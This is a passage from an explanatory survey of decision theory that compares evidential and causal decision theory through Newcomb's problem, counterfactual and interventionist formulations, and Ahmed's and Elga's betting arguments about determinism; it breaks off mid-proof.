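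His predictor is an unscrupulous researcher who sorts people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, and who knows how often each category takes one box. Say that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% to a category in which 55% do. If he predicted the majority choice in each category, he would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, he predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. He then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

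The hard part is finding out what people would do, because answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable. Neal's researcher uses faked testimonials to persuade a sample of people that they are facing a real predictor of a certain accuracy, and records what they choose. If he can't predict their choices that accurately, he tries again with a lower figure until he can achieve the accuracy he claims, which makes the claim true from then on. Perhaps no figure above 50.05% would work, but Neal sees little reason to expect that.

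If a participant knows her category and what the predictor does with it, her own choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. If she doesn't know her category, or knows it but knows nothing that distinguishes it from the others, her confidence that the prediction is correct should equal the advertised accuracy.

In an intermediate case, the advertised accuracy is 70%, the two categories contain 80% and 20% of people, and she has no idea how people in either tend to choose. Neal calculates that she should be about 72% confident in the prediction if she is in the larger category and 63% if she is in the smaller. Stronger opinions about how people in each category choose can distort these figures badly. In his most extreme example, she is 76.9% confident that the predictor is right if she takes one box, but only 28.7% if she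 takes both. Neal counts this as a failure to realise Newcomb's problem. Yet the box is then 76.9% likely to be full given one-boxing and 71.3% given two-boxing. This difference is far larger than the 0.001 that Jeffrey's condition requires, so EDT and CDT still disagree.

A participant also knows a lot about herself that the predictor doesn't, such as an odd upbringing or a clever argument she has just thought of, and may conclude that the statistics don't apply to her. Neal's predictor can make this less likely by keeping the categories secret. Neal concedes that only an experiment could show whether the whole scheme would work. There is a little evidence that it might. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but a simple rule applied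 to those answers afterwards would have correctly identified 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, since the researchers found it by looking at the same 40 people.

This largely meets Bermúdez's challenge, but only when the predictor is modestly accurate and participants don't know how he reaches his forecasts. Neal thinks that an accuracy like 99.99% would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, as he assumes, a participant can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. Taking only one box costs the real person $1,000 if she is real and gains the real person $1,000,000 if she is simulated. If she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, the average gain is $499,500. So if she cares about the real person in both cases, even CDT recommends taking one box.

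### Whether good news is a reason to act

Ahmed argues for EDT partly by removing the supposed counterexamples. He thinks the only realistic Newcomb problems are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where EDT's advice to cooperate isn't obviously wrong. He also attacks CDT directly, with bets on the past and on the laws of nature. The positive argument for one-boxing, often put as the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?", rests on the record of past players, to which the agent has no reason to think she is an exception.

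Causalists answer that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more, and that, as in Nozick's case of the scholar, an act isn't better or worse for what it merely indicates. Neal tries to make this vivid with an "impersonal" problem. The predictor makes one forecast for a whole town and fills everyone's box if most people there would take only one. A participant knows that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and thinks each is equally likely. Her own choice is evidence about the majority, so under EDT the expected value of one-boxing is $800,000 and that of two-boxing is $201,000. But within the town, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

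This shows that EDT can favour one-boxing even where no one-boxer is richer than any two-boxer in her town. But it doesn't fully answer the taunt. Across many such towns, half with a one-boxing majority and half with a two-boxing majority, one-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live where the boxes are full. Causalists still have to explain why the comparison within a town is the one that matters, and their answer is that nobody can move to another town by choosing a box.

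Pollock presses the objection by supposing that the predictor relies on a gene, and that the agent unexpectedly gets the chance to be tested for it before she chooses. Under EDT, she should then take both boxes whatever the result, because her choice is no longer evidence of what is in the box. Pollock concludes that she should take both even without the test. Ahmed replies that she faces a different problem once she has been tested. Her act is a symptom of what is in the box only until she learns the result, so it can be rational to take one box before learning it and both afterwards. Assuming that a symptom matters only if it is also a cause would beg the question against EDT.

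The reply is consistent, but it has strange consequences. Neal says that in his version of the smoking problem, EDT would have an agent pay to be tested for the lesion and then smoke regardless of the result, which he finds clearly irrational. EDT's advice about the gene test seems even stranger. With a credence of 0.5 in a full box, EDT values taking the test and then both boxes at $501,000, but one-boxing untested at $990,000. If choosing to avoid the test is no evidence about the gene, an evidentialist should refuse it even when it is free, and should pay up to $489,000 to stop anyone from telling her the result.

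## Supposing an act as a cause

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would pay nothing to avoid Pollock's gene test, because she will take both boxes whatever the result and the test can't change what is in the opaque box. CDT evaluates an act by what it would bring about and ignores what it merely indicates. Its founders turned this idea into three formulas. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024) that the formulas differ mainly in how much they assume is settled about what would happen if the agent acted.

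### Three formulas

The simplest formula comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper. It uses *counterfactuals*, statements of what would be the case if something were so. Write A □→ O for "if the agent did A, the outcome would be O". The expected utility of A is then

P(A □→ O₁) × U(O₁) + … + P(A □→ Oₙ) × U(Oₙ),

where O₁, …, Oₙ are the possible outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box would bring the agent $1,000,000 if the box is already full and nothing if it is already empty. If her credence that it is full is 0.5, one-boxing is worth $500,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

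This formula works only if there is a definite outcome that each act would have. Gallow imagines someone who asks $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. One might think it false that you would lose $99 if you took the bet, and also false that you would lose $100, because nothing determines how the coin would land. Your credence in each counterfactual should then be 0. The formula therefore gives this terrible bet a value of 0, which makes it no worse than declining.

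Lewis assumed less. He thought that it might be unsettled how the coin would land, but that there is a fact about what the *chances* would be. He defined a *dependency hypothesis* as a proposition that spells out, in as much detail as possible, which of the things that matter to the agent depend causally on what she does now, and how. In his version, each hypothesis contains one counterfactual per option, which gives the chances that would obtain if she chose it. The relevant hypothesis about the coin says that you would have an even chance of losing $99 or $100, so the bet is worth −$99.50. In general, the expected utility of A is

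P(K₁) × V(A and K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) × V(A and Kₙ),

where K₁, …, Kₙ are the dependency hypotheses and V is the news value that EDT uses. EDT could use the same list of hypotheses. It would weight each one by P(K *given A*) instead of P(K), and that is the whole difference between the two theories. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis says that the opaque box holds the million whichever act the agent performs, and another says that it is empty whichever act she performs. EDT weights the first at 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing, while CDT weights it at 0.5 for both.

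Skyrms uses Lewis's formula but describes the hypotheses differently. Each of his hypotheses fully specifies the factors that are causally relevant to the outcome but outside the agent's influence. He wanted to rely as little as possible on unexplained counterfactuals, because ordinary counterfactuals are ambiguous.

Sobel and Joyce doubted that even the chances are always settled. Suppose you had one more child than you ever actually have. What is the chance that she would become a dentist? Joyce thinks this question has no answer, because nothing about the actual world makes any particular figure reasonable. He and Sobel therefore use *imaging*, which moves the credence of each possible world to the nearest worlds where the agent performs the act. If several worlds are equally near, they share the credence. The act's expected utility is the average utility of all the worlds, weighted by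 the new credences.

If "nearest" means that the contents of the box stay the same, imaging changes the four-world table as follows:

| World | Payoff | Credence | Imaged on one-boxing | Imaged on two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1: one box, full | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0 |
| W2: one box, empty | $0 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0 |
| W3: two boxes, full | $1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 |
| W4: two boxes, empty | $1,000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.5 |

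To suppose one-boxing, the agent moves the credence of W3 to W1 and the credence of W4 to W2. Each one-boxing world then has a credence of 0.5, so the expected payoff of one-boxing is $500,000. To suppose two-boxing, she moves the credence of W1 to W3 and the credence of W2 to W4, and the expected payoff is $501,000. Conditioning on one-boxing would instead give W1 a credence of 0.99.

### When the formulas agree

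Gallow proves that the formulas give the same values under certain conditions. Lewis's formula reduces to Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper's if each act would make some outcome certain and the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Imaging reduces to Lewis's formula if the credences it assigns match the chances that would obtain. Skyrms's and Lewis's formulas agree, even if one holds more fixed than the other, if each hypothesis together with an act settles the chances and the agent's credences follow those chances. Newcomb's problem meets all these conditions, so every version of CDT recommends taking both boxes.

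When the chances are unsettled, Joyce allows the imaged credence to fall within a range. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that an act would give her a 0.5 chance of success, and 40% confident that there is no fact about what the chance would be. The settled part contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to success and the same to failure, so her imaged credence in success can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Lewis's formula does not cover the remaining 0.4. He assumed that such gaps never arise, but admitted to misgivings about the assumption.

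The formulas can also disagree when an agent has unusual evidence about the future. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, describes someone who would enjoy smoking but dreads cancer. An oracle tells her that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and shows her the result of a future test in which her lungs are black. On Sobel's version of CDT, she has a reason not to smoke, because smoking would raise the chance of cancer, but on Lewis's version she may as well smoke, roughly because the test result already settles that her lungs will be black. This disagreement doesn't arise in the standard Newcomb problem, where the agent's evidence is about the predictor's past record.

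Even in Newcomb's problem, though, it matters when the agent consults her credences. *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* shows that credences in counterfactuals about one's own acts collapse into evidential probabilities once one conditions on the act. In the example with four worlds, the agent is at first 50% confident that the box would be full if she took only that one. If she then takes it and updates on having done so, only W1 and W2 remain, and her credence in the same counterfactual rises to 0.99. Fusco regards this as a problem for the whole debate between CDT and EDT, since the probabilities that were supposed to separate the theories become equal. Even with the new credences, however, CDT still favors two-boxing. One-boxing is worth $990,000, but two-boxing would have been worth $991,000.

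### Why the past has to stay fixed

Imaging favours taking both boxes only because "nearest" meant that the contents of the box stay the same. Everyday counterfactuals don't always work like that. McNamara illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Fred stands on the edge of a tall building, then steps down without jumping. "If Fred had jumped, he would have died," says one onlooker. Another disagrees, saying that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net below, so he would have lived.

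Neither onlooker seems to have said anything false, but their statements can't both be true in the same sense. The first onlooker assumes the street below is unchanged, with no net. The second uses a *backtracking counterfactual*, which supposes a different past to explain how Fred came to jump. Lewis called counterfactuals of the first kind "standard" and argued that only these show what an event would cause.

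Newcomb's problem allows the same two readings. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that the agent took both boxes and got $1,000. On a backtracking reading, if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and she would have got $1 million. On the standard reading, the predictor would still have predicted two boxes, so she would have got nothing.

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, uses the backtracking reading to defend one-boxing. He grants that the contents of the box don't causally depend on the agent's act. But if she is certain that the predictor was right, his being right and her act together logically settle what the box contains. Horgan thinks this dependence is at least as important as causal independence, and that it clearly takes precedence when the agent is certain. In the nearest worlds, the predictor is then right if he is actually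 right, and wrong if he is actually wrong. Supposing one-boxing moves the credence of W4 to W1 and the credence of W3 to W2, so the one-boxing worlds W1 and W2 get 0.99 and 0.01. One-boxing scores $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in EDT.

Causalists reply that an agent wants to know what she can achieve from where she is, whereas backtracking tells her what would have had to be different for her to act differently. If Fred reasoned from the second onlooker's statement, he would wrongly conclude that jumping was safe. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, gives another example. Pete Carroll coached the Seattle Seahawks in a Super Bowl that they lost after he called for a pass on their last offensive play. To learn from the defeat, he should ask what would have happened if he had called for a run in that same situation, not how the earlier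 part of the game would have had to go for him to choose a run.

Fred's case is a powerful warning, but it differs from Newcomb's problem. Jumping is connected with nets because Fred jumps only when he has seen a net, so the connection would fail if he jumped because of the argument about nets. A good predictor takes the agent's arguments into account, so one-boxing could still be connected with full boxes even if she one-boxed because of that connection. Causalists need the further claim that a connection she can't influence gives her no reason to act, even if it would still hold when she acted on it.

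*Two-boxing is irrational* also points out an awkward consequence of their reading. Consider "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have predicted it" and "if I were to take both, the predictor would have predicted it". On the standard reading, one of these must be false even if the predictor is infallible, because the prediction is the same in both cases. That is doubtful as a claim about English, but Skyrms doesn't need the claim, since he stipulates that his counterfactuals hold fixed whatever the agent can't influence. Kevin Dorst concludes that theorists attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept something much closer to EDT than they expected or stop explaining CDT through counterfactuals.

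Another response is to let the counterfactuals backtrack and take both boxes anyway. John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer can do this and still rely on dominance, but Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that Fischer's defence fails.

Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence, made the more basic complaint that counterfactuals may give the causalist the right answer for the wrong reason. Stern's dissertation agrees. A smoker who knows that a gene causes both smoking and cancer can see that quitting won't change her genes without having a view about the meaning of "would", and most people who reason this way have no such view. Stern also takes up Joyce's objection that people can't form credences about anything as detailed as Lewis's dependency hypotheses, and proposes using hypotheses about what causes what instead.

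### Interventions on a causal graph

A *causal graph* represents such a hypothesis. Its nodes are variables, such as whether someone smokes, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. No chain of arrows leads back to where it started. The graph comes with a rule, the *Causal Markov Condition*, under which each variable, given its direct causes, is probabilistically independent of everything it doesn't influence.

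The computer scientist Judea Pearl used such graphs to define *interventions*. To intervene on a variable is to set its value directly, remove the arrows that lead into it, and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. Pearl writes do(smoke) for the supposition that someone intervenes to make the agent smoke.

A case of Stern's shows how this differs from conditioning. Smoking causes cancer, but a gene that makes people smoke also protects them against cancer, and the two influences cancel out in the statistics. Suppose that half of all people have the gene, and that 80% of them smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. The risks of cancer are:

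| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 17% | 37% |
| Don't smoke | 5% | 25% |

Smoking adds 12 percentage points to the risk of cancer, with or without the gene. But 80% of smokers have the gene, so their overall risk is 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 37% = 21%. Only 20% of non-smokers have it, so their risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25%, which is also 21%. So if an agent doesn't know whether she has the gene, learning that she smokes doesn't change her estimate of her cancer risk. An intervention cuts the arrow from the gene to smoking, so the probability that she has the gene is 0.5 whatever she does. The risk is then 27% under do(smoke) and 15% under do(don't smoke). In the smoking lesion problem, by contrast, smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it.

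In Newcomb's problem, suppose that half of all agents are disposed to take one box and half to take both, that everyone acts on their disposition, and that the predictor reads it with 99% accuracy. In the graph, one arrow runs from the disposition to the act, another from the disposition to the prediction, and a third from the prediction to the contents of the box. Setting the act to one-boxing cuts the arrow from the disposition to the act. The probability of a full box is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, the same as when we set the act to two-boxing. This gives CDT's usual figures without appealing to nearest worlds. However, Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that in graphs without cycles, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities. The graph can therefore be seen as specifying which worlds are nearest.

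### Whether a choice is an intervention

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek suggested that much of the quarrel between CDT and EDT is misplaced. They still suppose an act by conditioning, but the agent conditions on an intervention to bring the act about, which they treat as a separate cause with its own node in the causal graph. Nothing in the rest of the graph influences this node, so by the Causal Markov Condition it is no evidence about the gene, the lesion or the prediction. An agent who conditions on her intervention can therefore follow EDT's rule and still reach CDT's conclusions.

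The method also handles cases where act and outcome have no common cause. Stern imagines a planet where one gene disposes people to smoke, a different gene disposes them to get lung cancer, and either gene makes them short. Muggsy knows that he is short and is terrified of cancer. If each gene occurs independently in 10% of people, and only people with at least one of them are short, his credence that he has the cancer gene should be 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%. If he learned that he had the smoking gene, that would explain his height, and the figure would drop to 10%. Smoking is therefore good news, and EDT may recommend it although he would hate it and it would do him no good. Intervening to smoke would give him no evidence about which genes he has, so he should abstain.

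An agent's own choice may not be an intervention, however. In the model with dispositions, the predictor is right about only half of the people whose acts are set by intervention. An agent who believed she was one of them should no longer expect the predictor to be reliable about her, and his reliability is part of Newcomb's problem. In another paper, Stern defends the view that when a person makes a real choice, the existing chances don't compel or even incline her to choose one way or the other. If so, it is hard to see how someone could face a real choice while being 99% sure that the predictor has got it right. Pearl's version is easier to defend on this point, because an agent can use do(one box) to suppose the act without committing herself to any belief about how it will come about. But then the formalism gives her no new reason to suppose acts in this way, and an evidentialist can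 decline to do so.

Stern mentions two further difficulties. First, an agent who is unsure which causal graph is correct can rationally treat two variables as evidence about each other even though she is certain neither influences the other. Second, if she has evidence about the results of her intervention, as the smoker with the oracle does, the intervention may no longer be independent of its surroundings. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015) extends Glymour and Meek's proposal to such cases, including time travellers and agents with crystal balls.

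A different objection is that the graph doesn't determine which node the agent should set. If she sets her *disposition*, rather than her act, to one-boxing, the arrows to the prediction remain, and the probability of a full box is 0.99. Setting her disposition to one-boxing then scores $990,000, and setting it to two-boxing scores $11,000. The graph and the probabilities are unchanged. The blog post *Decision theory* argues more generally that Pearl's method explains how to calculate what "would" happen but leaves at least three plausible ways to set up the calculation for an agent. In functional decision theory, the agent intervenes at yet another place, the output of her decision function.

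Causalists answer that the agent should set whatever she now controls. She can still decide what to take, but it is too late to decide what kind of person the predictor examined. This seems right if the act and the disposition are as separate as they are in the graph. But the answer comes from a view about what the agent's options are, which cannot be derived from the graph.

### Setting a whole population's decision theory

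Sjölander (June 2026) puts both kinds of intervention into one model. His graphs contain nodes for an agent's act, the decision theory she follows and her beliefs about the world. In his equations, each variable depends on its causes and on background factors that the model does not explain. An "agent" is one complete setting of those background factors, so the model determines, for example, what utility each agent would have if someone set her act to smoking.

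In this framework, an agent follows EDT if she chooses the act with the highest average utility among people who perform it, and CDT if she chooses the act that would give the highest average utility if everyone had to perform it. Both averages come from her own model of the population, which may be wrong. Sjölander adds *personal decision theory* (PDT), under which the agent chooses the act that would be best for herself according to her model.

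He compares the theories from the position of a policymaker who wants the highest average utility and could make everyone follow the same theory, perhaps through education. He assumes that an agent's model is correct about whatever her theory requires her to calculate, and that a decision theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to, and not, say, by making people miserably introspective. He then proves that CDT does at least as well as any theory that makes everyone act alike, including EDT, and that PDT does at least as well as any theory.

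The proof is that each follower of PDT gets the best result available to her. In a version of his smoking example, 60% of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, and the reverse is true for the other 40%. Under CDT everyone smokes, since that is better on average, and the average utility is 0.6. Under PDT each person chooses what is better for her, so the average is 1.

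PDT has this advantage because its first assumption gives its followers perfect knowledge of how each act would turn out for them, whereas followers of CDT need only know the averages. But the three standard formulas for CDT use the agent's credences about her own situation and are not restricted to averages over a population. Someone who applied them with the same perfect knowledge would make the same choices as a follower of PDT. Sjölander himself suspects that some authors already understood CDT in this personal way.

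Much like Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper's formula, PDT also needs a fact about how each act would turn out for each agent. Pearl's theory of counterfactuals provides such facts by assuming that any probabilistic model can be made deterministic by adding unobserved variables. The statistician Philip Dawid has long objected that these variables may correspond to nothing real. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) shows that Dawid is right about this even in some simple cases. He rejects Dawid's further conclusion that counterfactuals are then meaningless, and gives a theory on which they have probabilities instead of definite answers. On this theory, even an agent with a perfect model could only calculate an expected utility.

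Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption. If the predictor can detect how an agent reasons, her decision theory affects the prediction as well as the act, and the optimality result no longer applies. With correct models, followers of CDT and PDT take both boxes, and followers of EDT take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they lead to the same act. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction would rise if the policymaker imposed CDT instead of EDT. CDT then gives the higher average payoff only if

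Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

If the predictor bases his forecasts only on age, sex and education, imposing a theory doesn't change them. Δ is then 0, and CDT yields $1,000 more than EDT. If he can read people's reasoning with 99% accuracy, Δ is 0.98, and the average payoffs are $990,000 for EDT and $11,000 for CDT.

This makes "which theory does better?" a precise question, and the answer depends on how the predictor works. But an agent in front of the boxes is choosing an act, not setting people's decision theories as the policymaker does. A two-boxer can agree that everyone would be richer if they had all been raised as evidentialists, and still say that taking both boxes is rational now.

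### Whether CDT is about causes at all

The usual slogan for CDT is to do whatever is likely to cause good results. In a 2023 article in *Mind*, Hedden argued that this is a mistake and we should replace CDT with *counterfactual decision theory*. He prefers the formula from Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper.

One of his cases involves *overdetermination*, where an event would have happened even without its actual cause. You want a window broken and don't care how it happens. I have just thrown a rock that is going to break it. If you throw one too, your rock will knock mine aside and break the window instead, but you will have wasted some energy. Throwing would cause the result you want, but you have no reason to throw, because the window would break anyway. Hedden acknowledges that every existing version of CDT implies that you shouldn't throw. He objects that this departs from the idea CDT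 is supposed to be based on.

In another case, an act *constitutes* the outcome you want instead of causing it. You like walks, and before dinner you can go for a walk or sit at home. Going for a walk doesn't cause you to go for a walk, so a theory that counts only what an act causes seems to leave out the walk's value. A theory that uses counterfactuals can include it, because it is trivially true that if you went for a walk, you would go for a walk.

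Gallow replies that Hedden has picked the wrong causal relation. *Token causation* holds between particular events, as when your throw causes the window to break. *Causal influence* concerns whether one thing makes a difference to another, as when the time you leave the house affects whether you catch the bus. If you throw your rock, you cause the window to break, so you can be blamed and should pay for the repair, even though whether you throw has no influence on whether it breaks. Token causation matters to responsibility, but under CDT, agents should ignore what they can't control. Since influence is what matters to control, CDT was always a theory about influence.

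He uses Lewis's formula to answer the case of the walk. Suppose the walk and the cake are each worth 2, and cake and jello are equally likely. The dependency hypotheses are that there will be cake whatever you do and that there will be jello whatever you do. Going for a walk is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and sitting at home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The formula evaluates the act together with each hypothesis, so it includes the value of the walk.

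Hedden thought otherwise because he took a dependency hypothesis to describe everything that doesn't causally depend on the agent's acts. Since an act doesn't cause itself, the hypothesis would include which act she performs, and so would contradict all her other options. Gallow finds no such definition in Lewis or Skyrms. Skyrms's hypotheses cover only what is outside the agent's influence, so they leave out her own choice. Lewis's hypotheses describe how the things she cares about depend on her choice, but not what she chooses.

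Gallow is right about the formulas, since none of them implies that anyone should throw the rock or skip the walk, but Hedden has a stronger case about the slogans. Gallow admits that the founders sometimes wrote as if they meant token causation, and that Lewis, in his informal description of dependency hypotheses, seems to assume that agents don't care which act they perform. He explains the name "causal" partly by saying that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce wanted a theory that people could accept whether they analysed influence through counterfactuals, chances or something else.

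According to Gallow, the counterfactuals that matter are by definition the ones that hold fixed whatever the agent doesn't influence. Lewis hoped to explain influence in terms of counterfactuals, so he couldn't define the counterfactuals in terms of influence without going in a circle. Skyrms could, because he started from influence. Whether influence or counterfactuals come first doesn't affect the advice about rocks and walks, but it matters in Hedden's remaining case, which concerns determinism. In that case, if the agent had acted differently, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different, although she seems unable to influence either.

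## What would differ if the agent chose otherwise

Suppose the past and the laws of nature together determine that an agent takes one box. If she had taken both boxes, either the past or the laws would have been different. But CDT holds fixed whatever she can't influence, which includes both the past and the laws. Arif Ahmed uses this conflict to construct two bets on which CDT appears to give terrible advice.

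### A small miracle or a slightly different past

McNamara starts with two natural requirements on the nearest world where an agent acts differently. That world should match the actual one in every particular fact up to the time of the act, and it should obey the actual laws of nature. By these requirements, Fred would have died if he had jumped off the roof, because there was no net below him and gravity would have worked as usual. But if the laws are deterministic, no world can meet both requirements perfectly, because the same past and the same laws would produce the same act.

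David Lewis's account gives priority to the past. The nearest world matches ours until shortly before the act, when a "small miracle" occurs, an event that breaks our laws just enough to bring the act about. After that, everything follows our laws again. In Ahmed's example from *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Richard Nixon doesn't press a button on his washing machine. The nearest worlds where he does press it are just like ours until, say, a neuron fires in his brain that didn't fire in ours. The firing is a miracle only by our laws, because those worlds have slightly different laws that allow it.

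On Cian Dorr's account, the actual laws hold without exception in the nearest worlds where the agent chooses otherwise. Large-scale history is the same in those worlds, but microscopic details differ all the way back. One of his arguments concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career correctly defending a deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank's career a mistake, which seems absurd.

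Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, object that it is also odd to say the early universe would have been different if I had dropped a cup. Dorr answers that the differences would be tiny and extremely specific. People spend their lives trying to discover the laws, but hardly anyone tries to work out exactly how atoms were arranged billions of years ago.

In an ordinary Newcomb problem, CDT recommends two-boxing on both accounts, because whether the opaque box holds a million dollars is part of large-scale history, which stays the same on both. The choice of account matters when someone offers the agent a bet on the laws or on the fine detail of the past.

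### Betting on the Laws

Let L be a set of deterministic laws that the agent is almost certain are the true ones. She cares only about money and must choose one of two bets:

| | L true | L false |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm L | $1 | $0 |
| Deny L | $0 | $1 |

The agent should clearly affirm L, a deterministic system of laws, because she is almost sure that it is true and nothing she does can affect whether it is. But causal decision theory, combined with Lewis's miracles, permits her to deny it. The argument relies on L being deterministic, meaning that any two worlds that obey L and match at one time match at all times.

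1. Suppose she affirms L and it is true, so she wins. The nearest worlds where she denies L have the same past. If they also obeyed L, they would match the actual world at all times, and she would affirm L in them. So they don't obey L, which means that she would also have won by denying it.
2. Suppose instead that she denies L, but would have won by affirming it. Then the nearest worlds where she affirms L obey it, and they share the actual past. If the actual world obeyed L too, she would be affirming it. She isn't, so L is false and her denial wins.
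3. So whenever it is true that she would win by affirming L, it is also true that she would win by denying it.
4. Her credence that she would win by denying L must therefore be at least as high as her credence that she would win by affirming it.
5. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0, so these credences are the expected utilities of the two bets. Denying L scores at least as well as affirming it, and CDT permits it.

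To see where the trouble comes from, suppose she is 99% sure of L and 60% confident that she will affirm it whether or not it is true. Suppose also that if L is false, it would be false whatever she did.

| | Credence | If she affirmed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L true, she affirms it | 0.594 | Win | Win |
| L true, she denies it | 0.396 | Lose | Lose |
| L false | 0.01 | Lose | Win |

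Affirming L is worth 0.594 and denying it is worth 0.604. Affirming scores so badly because of the worlds where L is true but she denies it. In those worlds, affirming L would have required a miracle that made L false. If she were more confident of affirming L, both scores would rise, but denying would still be 0.01 better.

On Dorr's account, her choice makes no difference to whether L would be true, so affirming L is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. But Williamson and Sandgren show that the same problem arises if she bets on the past instead. Suppose she is certain of determinism and 99% sure that the universe was once in a particular, exactly specified state. If it was, and she affirms this, then on Dorr's account, if she had denied it, the microscopic past would have been different. The universe would never have been in that exact state, so her denial would have won. The rest of the argument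 is the same as before, so CDT permits her to bet against something she is almost sure of.

### Betting on the Past

In Ahmed's other case, H is a proposition about the exact state of the world at some time in the distant past. The agent must take one of these bets:

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| The $1 bet | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |
| The $10 bet | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |

She knows that if H and L are both true, they determine that she takes the $1 bet. If L is true and H is false, those facts determine that she takes the $10 bet. As before, she is almost certain of L.

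On Lewis's account, the distant past would be the same whichever bet she took. Write h for her credence in H. CDT then evaluates the bets as follows:

1. If H is true, she would win $1 with the $1 bet and $10 with the $10 bet. Her credence in each of these counterfactuals is h.
2. If H is false, she would lose $10 with the $1 bet and $1 with the $10 bet. Her credence in each of these is 1 − h.
3. The $1 bet is worth h × 1 − (1 − h) × 10 = 11h − 10.
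4. The $10 bet is worth h × 10 − (1 − h) × 1 = 11h − 1.
5. The $10 bet is therefore worth $9 more, whatever h is, and CDT recommends it.

Yet if she takes the $10 bet, she can be almost certain that H is false and that she has lost $1. If she takes the $1 bet, she can be almost certain that she has won $1. If she is 99% confident in each case, EDT values the $1 bet at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = $0.89, and the $10 bet at 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1 = −$0.89.

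Ahmed tried the case on people in philosophy seminars and pubs, and everyone preferred the $1 bet. In his version the agent is certain of determinism, so a bookmaker who kept offering her the bets could be certain of making $1 each time she followed CDT. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment compares the $10 bet to a bet that one isn't taking that very bet.

Ahmed argues that CDT can't ignore the two cells of the table that, according to one objection, describe things that can't happen if determinism is certain. The agent's credence that she would win $10 by taking the $10 bet equals her credence in H, which is above 0 as long as she hasn't made up her mind. Without those cells, the $1 bet would win $1 and the $10 bet would lose $1, so CDT would seem to give the right answer.

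Hedden's case is similar, but the bet is on whether the past and the laws, *whatever they are*, determine that the agent takes the $1 bet. Winning $10 would then require a contradiction, not just a miracle. Hedden thinks CDT still recommends the $10 bet, because the agent can influence neither the past nor the laws. McNamara doubts that any version of CDT recommends it. But he concedes that Lewis's and Skyrms's versions may make no recommendation, because a full description of what the agent can't influence already determines what she will do.

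A two-boxer could accept the $10 bet, since the argument for it has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes. Ahmed points out that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even from an infallible predictor, but he has found nobody who prefers the $10 bet. Also, only someone with eccentric beliefs would think they were facing an infallible predictor, while plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

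Ahmed adds that giving up determinism wouldn't save CDT. Suppose the laws are only probabilistic, and a certain fact about the past is 20% likely if she bets on it to win $3 or lose $1, but 80% likely if she bets on it to win $1 or lose $3. Given her evidence, she can expect to lose $0.20 on the first bet and gain $0.20 on the second, yet CDT recommends the first. This version is less persuasive because it has the structure of a Newcomb problem with an 80% accurate predictor, and two-boxers already accept CDT's advice there.

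### Elga's challenge

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no single way of supposing that an act is performed supports two claims causalists would like to accept. The first is that if you care only about speaking the truth and are confident of some deterministic theory, you must say that it is true. The second is that if taking two boxes causally dominates taking one, you must take both.

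Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out the proof line by line. The agent can raise her hand or lower it. In one problem, raising it affirms L and lowering it denies L. In the other, raising it takes one box and lowering it takes both, and the opaque box holds the million if and only if H is true. Here H describes a past state such that, if L is true, she raises her hand if and only if H is true. Her credences under each supposition are:

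| | L and H | L but not H | H but not L | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose she raises her hand | a | 0 | b | c |
| Suppose she lowers her hand | 0 | e | d | f |

The two zeros are for combinations that contradict themselves. The rest of the proof is short:

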